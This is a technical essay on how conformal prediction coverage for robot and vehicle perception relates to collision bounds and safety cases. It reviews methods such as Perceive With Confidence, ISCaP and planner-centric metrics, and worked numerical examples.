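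The nuScenes lidar completes 20 turns a second, so points in the same scan can be recorded up to 0.05 s apart. A car travelling at 20 m/s moves 1 m in that time. The program that combines the points has to correct for this movement, and an error in the estimated speed shifts the points and any label drawn around them.

For a stationary obstacle, the ego vehicle's own movement creates the same mismatch, which is 2 m after 0.2 s at 10 m/s. The planner can correct for this because the vehicle measures its own speed, but it can't measure what the pedestrian will do.

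A designer can include the delay in calibration by comparing the box from one moment with the label from 0.2 s later. The score is then the shortfall at the time of use, and the usual guarantee applies to it. In nuScenes, annotators label only two frames a second, so the designer has to interpolate the later position. A straight line between two labels 0.5 s apart can be wrong by up to 0.22 m for a car that brakes at 7 m/s². If the car is oncoming, its real surface is closer than the interpolated label by that amount, so this label also stops short.

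The delay also varies. If processing takes longer when a scene contains many objects, a score based on the average delay is least accurate on crowded streets. The designer can avoid this by calibrating with the longest delay the system permits, but this widens the margins everywhere. The designer can instead group the calibration examples by delay and compute a threshold for each group, if every group has enough examples.

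## When does coverage also bound collisions?

Including the delay in calibration brings the label closer to what the vehicle will meet, but the vehicle can still cause harm when the prediction set covers the label. Coverage by itself bounds collisions only if the vehicle or robot can't hit anything while the set contains the label. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that this condition holds for a robot crossing a furnished room, under certain premises. Their method, PwC, enlarges the boxes from 3DETR, a pretrained network that finds objects in 3D point clouds, and passes them to a planner.

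### Calibrating on the worst view of a room

A robot's margin affects what the robot sees. Suppose engineers let a robot walk through calibration rooms, record its detector's errors and compute a margin from them. With the new margin, the robot keeps further from chairs and sees them from other positions, where the detector may make different errors. The calibration data then no longer represent the robot's views, even if the rooms are of the same kind. Dixit and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift.

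They avoid it by treating a whole room as one calibration example. For room i, let Aᵢ be the union of the labelled boxes and B(s, i) the union of the boxes predicted from robot state s. Write B(s, i) + q for the same boxes after every side has moved outwards by q metres. The score is

Uᵢ = the smallest q for which Aᵢ ⊆ B(s, i) + q from every state s.

If the boxes are 0.05 m too short when viewed from most positions and 0.70 m too short from one, the room's score is 0.70 m. The robot's path no longer matters, because the score already accounts for the worst view the robot could have had.

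The argument from this score to collisions has four steps.

1. Compute a threshold q̂ from the calibration rooms. If a new room is exchangeable with them, P(U ≤ q̂) ≥ 1 − ε, where ε is the miscoverage level per room.
2. In a room with U ≤ q̂, the enlarged boxes contain every labelled obstacle from every state.
3. The robot updates its map as it moves. A place stays occupied only if every view so far has put it inside an enlarged box, and the rest of the floor that the robot has seen becomes free. Every view puts the obstacles inside the boxes, so the free space never overlaps them.
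4. The planner keeps the robot in the free space and rejects any state from which a collision would be unavoidable. In this room, therefore, the robot hits nothing.

A collision can then happen only in a room with U > q̂, so the collision rate is at most ε, and the term for harm despite coverage is zero. (One line of the published proof defines the unsafe event as all the obstacles lying in the free space, although a single chair leg there would be enough for a collision. Containment rules out both, so the result holds.)

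The third step would fail if the guarantee applied to each view separately. If each view had an independent 85% chance of containing the obstacles, 20 views would all contain them in only 4% of rooms. A single bad view can permanently remove part of a chair from the map.

Dixit and colleagues also wanted the bound to hold with 99% confidence for their particular calibration set, not just on average over possible sets. With 400 rooms and ε = 0.15, this means using the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st.

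### The premises

| Premise | In the experiments | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The labelled boxes contain the physical objects | The simulator had exact models of the chairs, and a motion-capture system located the real ones | A floor lamp has no label, or a box leaves out an armrest |
| Obstacles stay still | The chairs did not move | Somebody pulls out a chair |
| The robot knows its own state | A camera and inertial sensors estimated the real robot's position | A position error of 0.20 m shifts every box by 0.20 m |
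| New rooms are exchangeable with the calibration rooms | The 400 calibration rooms were simulated and held 1 to 5 chairs | The robot enters a storeroom full of shelves |
| The sampled states stand for all states | Calibration used 2,000 fixed configurations | The detector loses a chair from a position between two samples |
| Calibration and mapping agree on what is in view | Calibration skipped objects out of view, and the planner treated hidden floor as unknown | Calibration skips a half-hidden chair, but the map marks part of its floor as free |
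| The planner can stay in the free space | It used a model of how the robot moves and brakes | The robot slips |

Without the first premise, the theorem bounds only collisions with labelled boxes. A margin of several tenths of a metre will often make up for a systematic omission from the labels, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

PwC depends especially on obstacles staying still, because the free space in its map can only grow. Once a patch of floor is marked as free from one view, no later view can mark it as occupied, so the robot could walk into a chair that has since been moved there, even if the chair is plainly visible.

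The sampling premise is easier to examine. If the 2,000 configurations were spread evenly over the 8 m × 8 m floor, neighbouring ones would be about 0.18 m apart. A detector's output can change over that distance, for instance when a chair back starts to hide the chair behind it. A team could measure how often this happens by sampling a few rooms much more densely.

### Simulated rooms and a real robot

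The main baseline used the same detector and planner but calibrated the miss rate averaged over rooms and robot states. In 100 new simulated rooms, the baseline robot collided in 14%, and its map marked part of an obstacle as free in 54%. The robot using PwC did not collide in any of them, but it reached its goal slightly less often.

Dixit and colleagues then made the planner give ten times more weight to the remaining distance to the goal. With average calibration, the share of rooms with a mapping error rose to 64%, but the collision rate fell to 2%. The perception component was the same in both tests, so its error rate alone could not have predicted the collision rate. PwC had no collisions with either planner, and it had mapping errors in at most 2% of rooms, well within its limit of 15%.

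For the hardware test, a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, walked through 30 chair layouts with a target of 85% safe trials. PwC enlarged the boxes by 0.73 m, and the robot was safe in 90% of trials, or 27 of 30. Average calibration gave a margin of 0.02 m. The map then contained errors in every trial, and the robot hit a chair in half of them. (The simulated robot's margins were nearly the same, at 0.75 m and 0.05 m.)

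The two margins differ so much because most views are good. If the boxes fall 0.70 m short in 5% of views, average calibration at an 85% target needs no margin for those views. But a robot that takes 40 independent views on its way to the goal has an 87% chance of getting at least one of them.

The difference between the methods in the hardware test is too large to be due to chance. It is less certain that PwC met its 85% target, since a 95% interval for 27 successes in 30 trials runs from about 73% to 98%. The real rooms also contained 4 to 8 chairs, more than most of the calibration rooms. The test therefore shows that the margin can still work when the rooms change from simulated to real, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

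Such a margin, 0.73 m on each side, leaves 0.34 m between two chairs 1.8 m apart. PwC remains usable because combining views shrinks the occupied area again. Training the detector further on similar rooms also helps, if enough rooms remain for calibration. With 400 rooms split evenly between training and calibration, the margin was 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of trials. With 300 for training and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 m and the success rate fell to 76%. The margin rose because, with only 100 calibration rooms, the 99% confidence requirement selects the 94th smallest score, which is close to the worst room's.

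The method also works without boxes. Dixit and colleagues point out that one can replace the margin with any single setting that enlarges the occupied region, such as the probability above which an occupancy grid cell counts as occupied.

### Objects that might move or fall

Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Semantic Safety*, replace the premise of static obstacles with calibrated predictions of movement. In one of their simulated scenes, a loose ceiling fixture hangs above a clear floor. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, estimates when the fixture will detach, and a simple physical model computes how it will fall. For each calibration episode, the score is

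R = max ‖pⱼ(τ) − p̂ⱼ(τ; t)‖ / σⱼ(τ; t),

where pⱼ(τ) is the true position of object j at time τ and p̂ⱼ(τ; t) is the prediction made at time t. The scale σⱼ is the largest error for that kind of prediction in the training data. The maximum runs over all objects, observation times and future times on a list fixed in advance, so one threshold covers the whole episode. Adding a known radius for each object turns the region for its position into a region for its body.

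If a required prediction is missing, R is infinite. Undetected objects therefore count against the system, whereas calibration on matched pairs leaves them out. With 1,000 calibration episodes and a miscoverage level of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest score, so it stays finite only if at most 49 episodes have a missing prediction. With 50, the threshold is infinite and every prediction set fills the floor, which means it always contains the object but leaves the robot nowhere to go. The robot then carries out an emergency response, which Kim and colleagues say does not itself certify safety. For example, stopping directly under the fixture would be the wrong response.

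The method therefore checks the robot's response as well as the prediction. A filter tests whether the robot could brake to a stop without entering any predicted region, and changes the command while such a stop is still possible. In one trial, the robot began to brake 2.9 seconds before the fixture came loose.

The robot avoided collisions in 99.3% of 150 simulated episodes with falling fixtures, collapsing stacks and toppling dominoes. When the same braking filter used only the current positions of objects, the rate was 43.3%. But the system without the conformal margin achieved 98.7%, which is one fewer collision-free episode than the full method. Nearly all of the gain came from predicting the movement, and the experiment was too easy to show whether calibration helps. Episodes in which the robot stopped and never reached its goal also counted as safe.

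The guarantee covers only listed objects with known radii, and only if their movement does not depend on the robot's actions. A person who steps aside for the robot breaks that assumption. Coverage also holds only at the listed times. In the stack scenes, the model predicted positions 0.5 s apart, so a block moving at 2 m/s travels a metre between predictions.

### People working beside a robot arm

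In factories, the moving object is often a person's arm. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) uses cameras to predict the positions of 13 body joints over the next 0.4 s. The score for a joint is the distance between its predicted and true positions, divided by the predicted uncertainty. Calibration gives a sphere for each joint at each time step. The system joins neighbouring spheres into capsules, adds standard body dimensions, and lets the robot continue only if it could stop before touching any capsule.

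Thumm and colleagues separate two events. A prediction failure, F, means that some joint lies outside its sphere. A dangerous failure, D, means that the robot touches the person although the check had passed its movement as safe. While all the joints are inside their spheres, the check rules out contact, so D can happen only together with F. The rate of dangerous failures per hour is therefore

N × P(F) × P(D | F),

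where N = 900,000 is the number of checks in an hour, one every 4 ms.

To estimate P(D | F), they took the 436 prediction failures in their test data and replayed them with the person at random positions around a simulated robot arm. In 265 billion placements, four produced a dangerous failure. The upper confidence limits are about 0.013 for P(F) and 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ for P(D | F), which gives

900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

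This is just below the one-in-a-million limit of performance level d, which collaborative robots commonly have to reach. Thumm and colleagues call the result necessary but not sufficient for that level, since the standard also covers matters such as hardware and software faults.

Coverage contributes little to this result. A P(F) of 0.013 would allow prediction failures in 11,700 checks per hour. The bound is low because most failures happen when the person is far from the arm. In the simulation, people were in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. If a worker spent 23 minutes per hour there and the dangerous failures rose in proportion, the bound would be ten times higher and exceed the limit.

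The stated confidence of 99.999% also needs care because the placements reuse the same 436 failures, all from one test subject. Billions of repetitions add information about where a person might stand, but not about other ways the predictor might fail. The system also assumes that only one person is present. When it rejects a camera image as unfamiliar, it reuses an earlier prediction, and the calibration did not cover that case.

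Most of the practical benefit comes from smaller regions. Their median volume was 0.090 m³, compared with 0.686 m³ for the usual model, in which any part of the body may move at 2 m/s in any direction. Another version, which used a single threshold for all joints and times, produced no dangerous failures in the simulation, but its median volume was 0.413 m³ and its largest regions were bigger than those of the usual model.

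### Scoring decisions

All these methods still require the prediction set to contain the whole obstacle, including parts that the robot would never approach. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* calibrates the planner's options directly. Let u be a decision, such as a path, and let f(u; X, Y) measure how far it violates a safety constraint when Y is the true label. The decision is safe if f ≤ 0. Let D(X; λ) be a set of permitted decisions that shrinks as λ grows, for example all paths that stay at least λ metres from the predicted obstacle. The score is

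V = the smallest λ for which every decision in D(X; λ) is safe.

With a threshold λ̂ computed from these scores in the usual way,

P(every decision in D(X; λ̂) is safe) ≥ 1 − α,

so the planner can choose any permitted path, whatever else it wants to optimise.

Suppose the predicted box for a parked car is 0.80 m short on the pavement side and 0.10 m short on the lane side. Calibration on the label would use the largest side error, 0.80 m, as the score. If every available path passes on the lane side, the decision score is only 0.10 m. The paper proves that its method always leaves the planner at least as many options as the corresponding standard calibration, for two common ways of building the permitted set.

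The difference was large in a simulation where a vehicle had to avoid a moving obstacle. The obstacle occasionally jumped far sideways, which produced large prediction errors but often no danger. With a constraint on the minimum distance over ten time steps, calibrating on the obstacle's path left the planner with no permitted decisions in any test. Calibrating on decisions met the 90% target and more often left the planner with options. An empty set of decisions satisfies the guarantee trivially.

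The constraint still has to describe the harm, and two constraints from the paper's experiments would not. One requires the average squared distance over ten time steps to be at least 0.25. A path that runs through the obstacle at one step and stays 2 units away at the other nine has an average squared distance of 3.6, so it counts as safe. The other, from the experiment on COCO photographs, counts a selection of detections as safe for an object if one box of the right class covers 60% of the object's label. The new score needed an average of 12.4 boxes per object, compared with 82.8 for the standard score, but two fifths of a pedestrian could be outside the box. If the label for a parked car leaves out its open door, f also treats a path through the door as safe.

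The score can also be hard to compute, because each calibration example requires a search for the most dangerous decision still permitted. For realistic paths, this search may have no exact solution. In that case, the paper uses an upper bound on the score, which keeps the guarantee but leaves fewer options.

### Trajectories that end in a simulated collision

A designer can also make the collision itself the label. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, took trajectories planned in the driving simulator CARLA and had the simulated car follow each one for 2.5 s. They labelled a trajectory "unsafe" if the car hit anything. A vision-language model then predicted the label from the camera image with the trajectory drawn on it.

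Because unsafe trajectories are rare, Marques and colleagues use class-conditional coverage, with a separate threshold for each label. This gives

P("unsafe" not in the set | trajectory unsafe) ≤ α.

They also give more weight to calibration scenes that resemble the current one, and replace the model's own answer with the output of a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state. The table shows results for two models, Qwen and Cosmos, at α = 0.1.

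| Method | Unsafe trajectories flagged, Qwen / Cosmos | Safe trajectories flagged, Qwen / Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 4.6% / 39.1% | 0.3% / 1.9% |
| One threshold for both labels | 70.9% / 66.7% | 15.4% / 11.9% |
| Full method | 89.6% / 88.4% | 51.8% / 44.5% |

We can derive this guarantee without reasoning about boxes or free space. If every alarm led to a safe alternative, the chance of following an unsafe trajectory would be at most α times the share of proposed trajectories that are unsafe.

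The false alarms make that condition hard to meet. Suppose one trajectory in 1,000 is unsafe. Out of 100,000 trajectories, the Qwen version would flag about 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 51,700 safe ones, so fewer than one alarm in 500 would be genuine. A car that braked at every alarm would hardly move and might cause rear-end collisions.

The label also depends on the 2.5 s limit. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs four seconds to stop. If a trajectory ends after 2.5 s with the car still travelling at that speed 10 m from a wall, it is labelled "safe" although the crash is unavoidable. PwC's planner rejects such states, and a better label would count them as unsafe, for example by requiring that the car can still stop in time when the trajectory ends. The labels also depend on how realistically the simulated pedestrians and drivers behave.

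### Margins learned from the surroundings

*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) takes a less direct approach, training a small network to choose the margin at each point of a robot's path from 20 features, including the width of the passage, the clearance and the curvature of the path. Training penalises a margin that is too small four times as heavily as one that is too large. A final calibration step adjusts all the margins.

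The tests used five simulated environments with poor sensing, including obstacles the robot could not see and errors in its position. The table gives averages over them.

| | Fixed conformal margin | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 87.8% | 91.5% |
| Extra path length | 12.2% | 4.5% |
| Share of the path within 0.20 m of an obstacle | 1.8% | 2.9% |

With the learned margin, the robot came close to obstacles more often but failed less often. Kumar and colleagues explain that the network allowed small clearances in harmless places and kept larger ones at doorways and corners. This is good evidence that a fixed margin wastes space and that average closeness to obstacles is a poor measure of risk.

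The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. Coverage applies to single points, not to a whole path, which had about 36 points in one environment. The printed formulas also have a problem in the calibration step, which computes a high quantile of the amount by which the predicted margin exceeds the true distance, then adds that quantile to the margin. The conformal argument shows only that the margin minus this quantile rarely exceeds the true distance, which does not establish that the enlarged margin is wide enough.

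A learned score also reflects its designer's priorities. In the same paper's object detection tests, the intervals around box edges were 46% to 54% narrower than with standard calibration, at about 90% coverage. But Kumar and colleagues had set a coverage target of 85% for large objects and 90% for small ones, and actual coverage was 84.7% and 94.2% respectively. For collision avoidance, large objects should have the higher target, since large boxes often belong to the nearest vehicles.

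### How many examples would a useful target need?

The targets in most of these experiments, between 5% and 15%, are far too high for a road vehicle, and lowering them takes much more data. To bound PwC's collision rate at one room in 1,000 with 99% confidence, a team would need at least 4,603 calibration rooms, because 0.999⁴⁶⁰³ ≈ 0.01. With exactly that many, the threshold is the largest calibration score. If the detector missed a chair from a single position in one room, the margin around the nearest predicted box would have to extend to that chair, perhaps several metres away. In practice, the team could reach the target only with a better detector.

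PwC needs no collisions in its data, because the argument about the planner connects labels to harm. Using collision labels makes that argument unnecessary but requires harmful examples. To miss at most one unsafe trajectory in 1,000, Marques and colleagues would need at least 999 unsafe examples in their final calibration step. They had 856, and these were video frames from at most 30 scenarios, so many showed the same near-collision a fraction of a second apart. They acknowledge that this breaks exchangeability.

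Real driving records can't easily fill the gap. Collisions are rare, and a recording shows only what happened with the margin the vehicle used. Conformal risk control requires the loss on each example at every margin the designer might choose, so the other margins have to be simulated. It also doesn't allow the loss to rise with the margin. A loss that counted every collision could do so, because a larger margin can cause needless braking and therefore rear-end collisions. A loss that counted only collisions with undetected or underestimated obstacles might be allowed, but it would leave out those rear-end collisions.

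Thumm and colleagues' replay is a compromise that uses real perception errors and simulates only the encounters. A driving team could do the same by inserting recorded detector errors into many simulated approaches to a parked car. The team would have to collect errors from many roads and vehicles, and measure them against scans that include open doors.

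## How should a safety argument use perception coverage?

Tests with replayed detector errors and scans of open doors can show how often a vehicle would hit a parked car. Before the vehicle goes on the road, someone also has to argue that this rate is low enough and that the tests represent real driving. Engineers make this argument in a document called a safety case, which divides the claim "this vehicle is acceptably safe" into smaller claims and supports the smallest ones with tests or analysis.

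A coverage guarantee can support a claim at the bottom of a safety argument, but the steps linking that claim to the top one are often missing. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from an earlier template. The template's top claim is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. One of its bottom claims is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

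### From a crash rate to a missed frame

Salay and colleagues fill this gap with the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). It starts from a limit on the probability that a perception error causes a crash, and divides that limit like a budget. Each share goes to one driving situation and the sequences of errors that would be dangerous in it. For each share,

P(crash) ≤ exposure × error rate × crash rate.

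Exposure is how often the situation occurs, the error rate is the chance of a dangerous sequence in that situation, and the crash rate is the chance that such a sequence ends in a crash. Engineers must also show that perception cannot cause a crash in this situation without one of the listed sequences. A residual share of the budget covers unlisted situations.

ISCaP counts an output as an error when it differs from the correct output. In practice, the correct output comes from labels, so if a label leaves out the open door, a box that matches the label is not an error. If the vehicle then hits the door, the claim that every crash involves a listed error is false. Harm despite coverage therefore falls under this claim, which coverage data can't support.

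Salay and colleagues work through one situation, a stopped car ahead of a vehicle travelling at 11.11 m/s (40 km/h). The detector is PointPillars.

1. Physical analysis and simulation show that losing the brakes for 0.48 s at the worst moment makes a crash unavoidable. At ten frames a second, that is five frames. The tracker forgets a car only after nine consecutive misses, so a crash needs at least 14 missed frames.
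2. In KITTI frames with a car ahead, the detector missed it in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. The upper limits at 99% confidence are 6.7% and 11.0%.
3. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is at most 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones. Weighted by how common the scenes are, this gives 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per approach.
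4. With one approach every 500 m and a crash rate conservatively set to 1, the bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

The last figure looks small because a frame lasts only a tenth of a second. It allows one crash every 5,000 km, or about 320 per million miles, more than the 89 in the earlier claim. The true rate may be far lower because several of the assumptions are conservative.

Crowded scenes contribute almost nine tenths of the bound, although the detector missed a smaller share of cars there, because the estimated miss rate of 4.5% is based on only three misses in 67 frames and is very uncertain. Salay and colleagues computed the upper limits with a normal approximation, which is unreliable for such small counts. An exact binomial interval at the same confidence raises the upper limit for crowded scenes from 11.0% to about 15% and makes the bound per approach about 16 times higher.

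The assumption of independent misses is also doubtful. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector which misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 went undetected in every frame, the chance of 14 misses would be at least 10⁻³ per approach, ten times the published bound, but the miss rate per frame would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points.

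### The steps from coverage to a hazard

A conformal guarantee could replace the miss rate in this argument. Suppose a team can guarantee that the prediction set contains the label in 99.9% of encounters with a parked car. To conclude that the vehicle rarely hits parked cars, the team needs evidence for each of these steps.

| What the team must show | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A covered label leaves no dangerous shortfall on the side the vehicle passes | The formula of the score and the worst box it accepts |
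| Missed cars count as uncovered | The matching rule, the dataset's filters and an audit for missing labels |
| No part of the car extends beyond the set by more than the planner's clearance | Measurements that don't follow the annotation rule |
| The planner keeps its clearance from the whole set | Tests of the planner, including braking and delay |
| The 99.9% applies to encounters of this kind | Calibration data from such encounters, with each encounter counted once |

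Exposure then turns the earlier bound on harm per encounter into a rate. With N encounters per hour,

crashes per hour ≤ N × (α × c + r),

where c is the chance that an uncovered label leads to a crash and r is the chance of a crash with the label covered. If the first four steps held without exception, r would be zero.

For N = 100 and α = 0.001, the cautious choice of c = 1 allows one crash every ten hours. A team can estimate c by simulation, as Thumm and colleagues did for the robot arm. If c is 0.0005, the first term falls to 0.00005 crashes per hour. But an r of 0.0001 would add 0.01 crashes per hour, 200 times the first term.

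### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 covers road-vehicle hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, where everything works as designed but the design is inadequate. The open door falls under ISO 21448, because neither the detector nor the planner is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI components.

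ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't give designers a value for α. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The document offers principles for an argument specific to each project, and leaves hazard analysis to engineers working on the whole vehicle. A coverage rate would fit under its clause on metrics and thresholds, and an annotation rule under its clause on the safety analysis of datasets. Another clause covers the role of quantitative targets alongside qualitative arguments. The August 2024 draft also includes examples of how to justify an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence separately, as the steps in the table require.

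In the United States, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600, 2020) requires a safety case built from claims. A later edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and its lists of topics as incomplete. UL Standards & Engagement gives the example of a pedestrian who steps into the road unexpectedly. The safety case should explain how perception, prediction and braking respond, which timing assumptions they use and what evidence supports the response. A third-party summary, *UL 4600*, lists labelling accuracy among the topics.

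These standards therefore give designers a reason to examine labels and planner behaviour, but following them does not by itself show that a particular score is the right one.

### Running the planner on the labels

Engineers can look for harm that occurs even when prediction sets cover the labels by running the planner in simulation with the labels in place of the detector's output. Prediction error then can't explain any remaining collisions. To separate the other causes, engineers can run the same encounters three times, with a different input each time. The figures here are invented, for 10,000 encounters with parked cars.

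| Input to the planner | Collisions |
|---|---|
| The full physical shapes | 2 |
| The labels | 40 |
| The prediction sets | 25 |

Either the planner caused the two collisions in the first run or they were unavoidable. The other 38 in the second run come from what the labels leave out. The third run has fewer collisions than the second because the margins around the boxes sometimes happen to contain an open door. The second run, which uses the labels, is therefore useful for finding a cause. The third run estimates the collision rate of the deployed system, and any collision in it where the set contained the label counts as harm despite coverage.

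The simulated labels have to follow the annotators' rules. If the simulator draws boxes around the whole object, including any doors, the second run won't reveal the problem.

The vehicle should also carry out its own decisions during the test. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared NAVSIM, which scores a driving system's plans without carrying them out, with Bench2Drive, which lets the system drive. NAVSIM's overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Bench2Drive's driving score, but its collision measure alone had a correlation of only 0.45. The lower correlation may be because small deviations build up as the vehicle drives. Checking recorded paths against labels may therefore miss some collisions.

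### Auditing covered cases

A simulation includes only the shapes that somebody modelled, so the second test uses real objects. The team draws a random sample of encounters in which the set contained the label, then scans each object at close range, as in the side-mirror example. An encounter fails if any part of the object extends beyond the set by more than the planner's clearance.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

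(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 clean encounters, the team can claim a failure rate of at most 0.1%. At 100 encounters an hour, that still allows a contact every ten hours. To claim a rate of at most one in a million, the team would need about three million clean encounters. If one of the 3,000 fails, the bound rises to 0.16%. The normal approximation from the stopped-car example gives a bound of zero when there are no failures, so it's useless here.

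The encounters have to be independent. Thirty parked cars filmed for 100 frames each provide 3,000 measurements, but if each car's shape stays the same, the bound is about 10% rather than 0.1%.

Random sampling is also inefficient for rare shapes. If one parked car in 1,000 has an open door, a sample of 3,000 contains three on average and has a 5% chance of containing none. A team that suspects that open doors are a problem should measure a separate sample of them. In the example from the beginning, the set and the clearance together reach 0.60 m from the body and the door reaches 0.90 m, so the first car in that sample would reveal the problem. If the team fixed it and then measured 300 open doors without a failure, the failure rate among them would be at most 1%, which adds at most 0.001% to the rate for all parked cars. The bound for cars with closed doors would still be about 0.1%, which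 includes failures caused by unusual shapes that nobody suspected.

### Metrics based on the planner

Instead of following each error through to a collision, a team can measure how much it changes the vehicle's plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, introduced the best-known measure of this kind, planning KL-divergence (PKL). They trained a neural network to predict where a car will drive, given a map and the objects around it. PKL runs this network twice, once with the labels and once with the detections, and adds up the differences between the two predictions over roughly the next four seconds:

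PKL = Σ D_KL(positions given labels ‖ positions given detections).

Suppose the network can only brake or continue at one moment. Given the labels, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to braking and 0.1 to continuing. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the probabilities are reversed, that moment adds 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 1.76. If the missed pedestrian is behind a fence and the probabilities don't change, the miss adds nothing.

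In scenes where PKL disagreed with standard metrics, people agreed with PKL 79% of the time. This is good evidence that PKL matches human judgement about which errors matter, although the study did not measure collisions. PKL also depends on the network, whose most probable position was on average 1.27 m from where the car actually drove. That is too coarse for judging whether a vehicle passes a door at 0.50 m. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that PKL agreed with average precision overall but differed at intersections, at high speed, in rain and at night. One proposed improvement is to give the network the intended route, including whether the car will turn left or right.

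PKL is zero whenever the detections equal the labels. If both leave out the open door, the detector gets a perfect score. A detector that finds the door changes the plan, so it scores worse than one that misses it.

Later measures assess other consequences of an error but still use the labels as the reference. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) measures the change in the planner's costs. In one scene, false objects close to the vehicle barely changed its behaviour but sharply raised these costs, so the new measure detected an error that PKL had missed.

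Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, translate errors into physical effort. A false object counts for the speed that the vehicle would lose by braking for it, and a missed one for the hardest braking it would require. A third measure gives the effort of steering around the object. For a missed stationary object, the required braking is

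a = v² / (2(R − v·t)),

where v is the vehicle's speed, t its reaction time and R the distance to the object's centre. On two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the chosen thresholds for concern.

Measuring distance to an object's centre makes long objects look less dangerous. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 s must brake at 2.9 m/s² to stop within 20 m, the distance to the centre of a truck ahead. If the truck is 16 m long, its rear is 12 m away, and the vehicle must brake at 5.6 m/s² to stop before reaching it. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their measures to find errors worth investigating, not to replace tests in which the vehicle drives. The same limit applies to *EPSM* (2025), which combines object and lane errors into a single score and warns that the score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

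### Conservative models of perception

A safety case needs a bound on the collision rate for a particular controller, which these metrics don't provide. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) computes such a bound for a car that brakes automatically for a stationary obstacle. The paper calls a model conservative if the lowest probability of safety it gives is no higher than the true probability. The method has four steps.

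1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. In each bin, count how often the detector found the obstacle and compute an exact binomial confidence interval for the detection rate. The bins share the permitted error, so with 40 bins and 5% in total, each gets 0.125%.
3. Widen each interval to allow for changes in the detection rate within the bin, as estimated from a curve fitted to all the data.
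4. Combine the intervals with a model of the brakes and controller. A program then searches the intervals for the highest and lowest possible chance of a collision.

Narrow bins contain few examples and so have wide confidence intervals, while wide bins need more widening in the third step.

In the CARLA simulator, a car using the YOLO11 detector crashed in 330 of 500 runs that started at 20 m/s, 50 m from the obstacle. The method's range contained the measured crash rate at every bin width. The range from a simpler model, which used the detection rates without confidence intervals, never contained it. This is good evidence that ignoring sampling error can give a false picture of safety. The crash rate also shows that a conservative estimate does not mean the car is safe.

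The proof assumes that the widening in the third step is large enough, which depends on the fitted curve. The model also treats misses as independent once the distance is known, so unusual cars cause the same difficulty as in the stopped-car example. The only obstacle in the test was a red Toyota Prius, and the simulator supplied its exact distance.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, use conformal prediction to bound the error in a perception estimate, such as the car's position in its lane. They then compute every state the vehicle could reach with errors of that size. If none of these states is unsafe, the vehicle stays safe with probability at least 1 − α over the whole run. A Bonferroni correction over 100 time steps would require at least 1,999 calibration runs at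 α = 0.05. Geng and colleagues instead give each region of the state space its own error bound, because the error often depends on where the vehicle is and how fast it is moving. In tests with a simulated car on a hill and a small racing car, this gave much smaller reachable sets than an earlier method that varied the bounds over time.

Here coverage does lead to a claim about the whole system, but only because the method also has the true states in the calibration data, a model of how the vehicle moves, a fixed controller and a correct description of the unsafe region. Engineers can supply all of these for a racing car between fixed walls. On a street, the unsafe region would have to include the open door before the calculation could rule out hitting it.

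### How much weight should α carry?

Safety arguments have good reason to include coverage. If the data are exchangeable, the guarantee holds for any detector, and a reviewer can check it on new data. Coverage also fits the way teams develop software. Salay and colleagues point out that when engineers retrain a detector, they need to remeasure only the error rates at the bottom of the argument and can then calculate the limits above them. They could update a coverage rate in the same way.

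A precise α may draw attention away from premises that have no number. The stopped-car example ends with a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ plus a residual that Salay and colleagues leave unspecified. They suggest basing the residual on a list of crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes in the United States. But the remaining 0.6% is a share of crashes, not a probability per frame. Most of the drivers were also human, and a person who sees an open door knows what it is, so crash records may not show how often software would overlook one.

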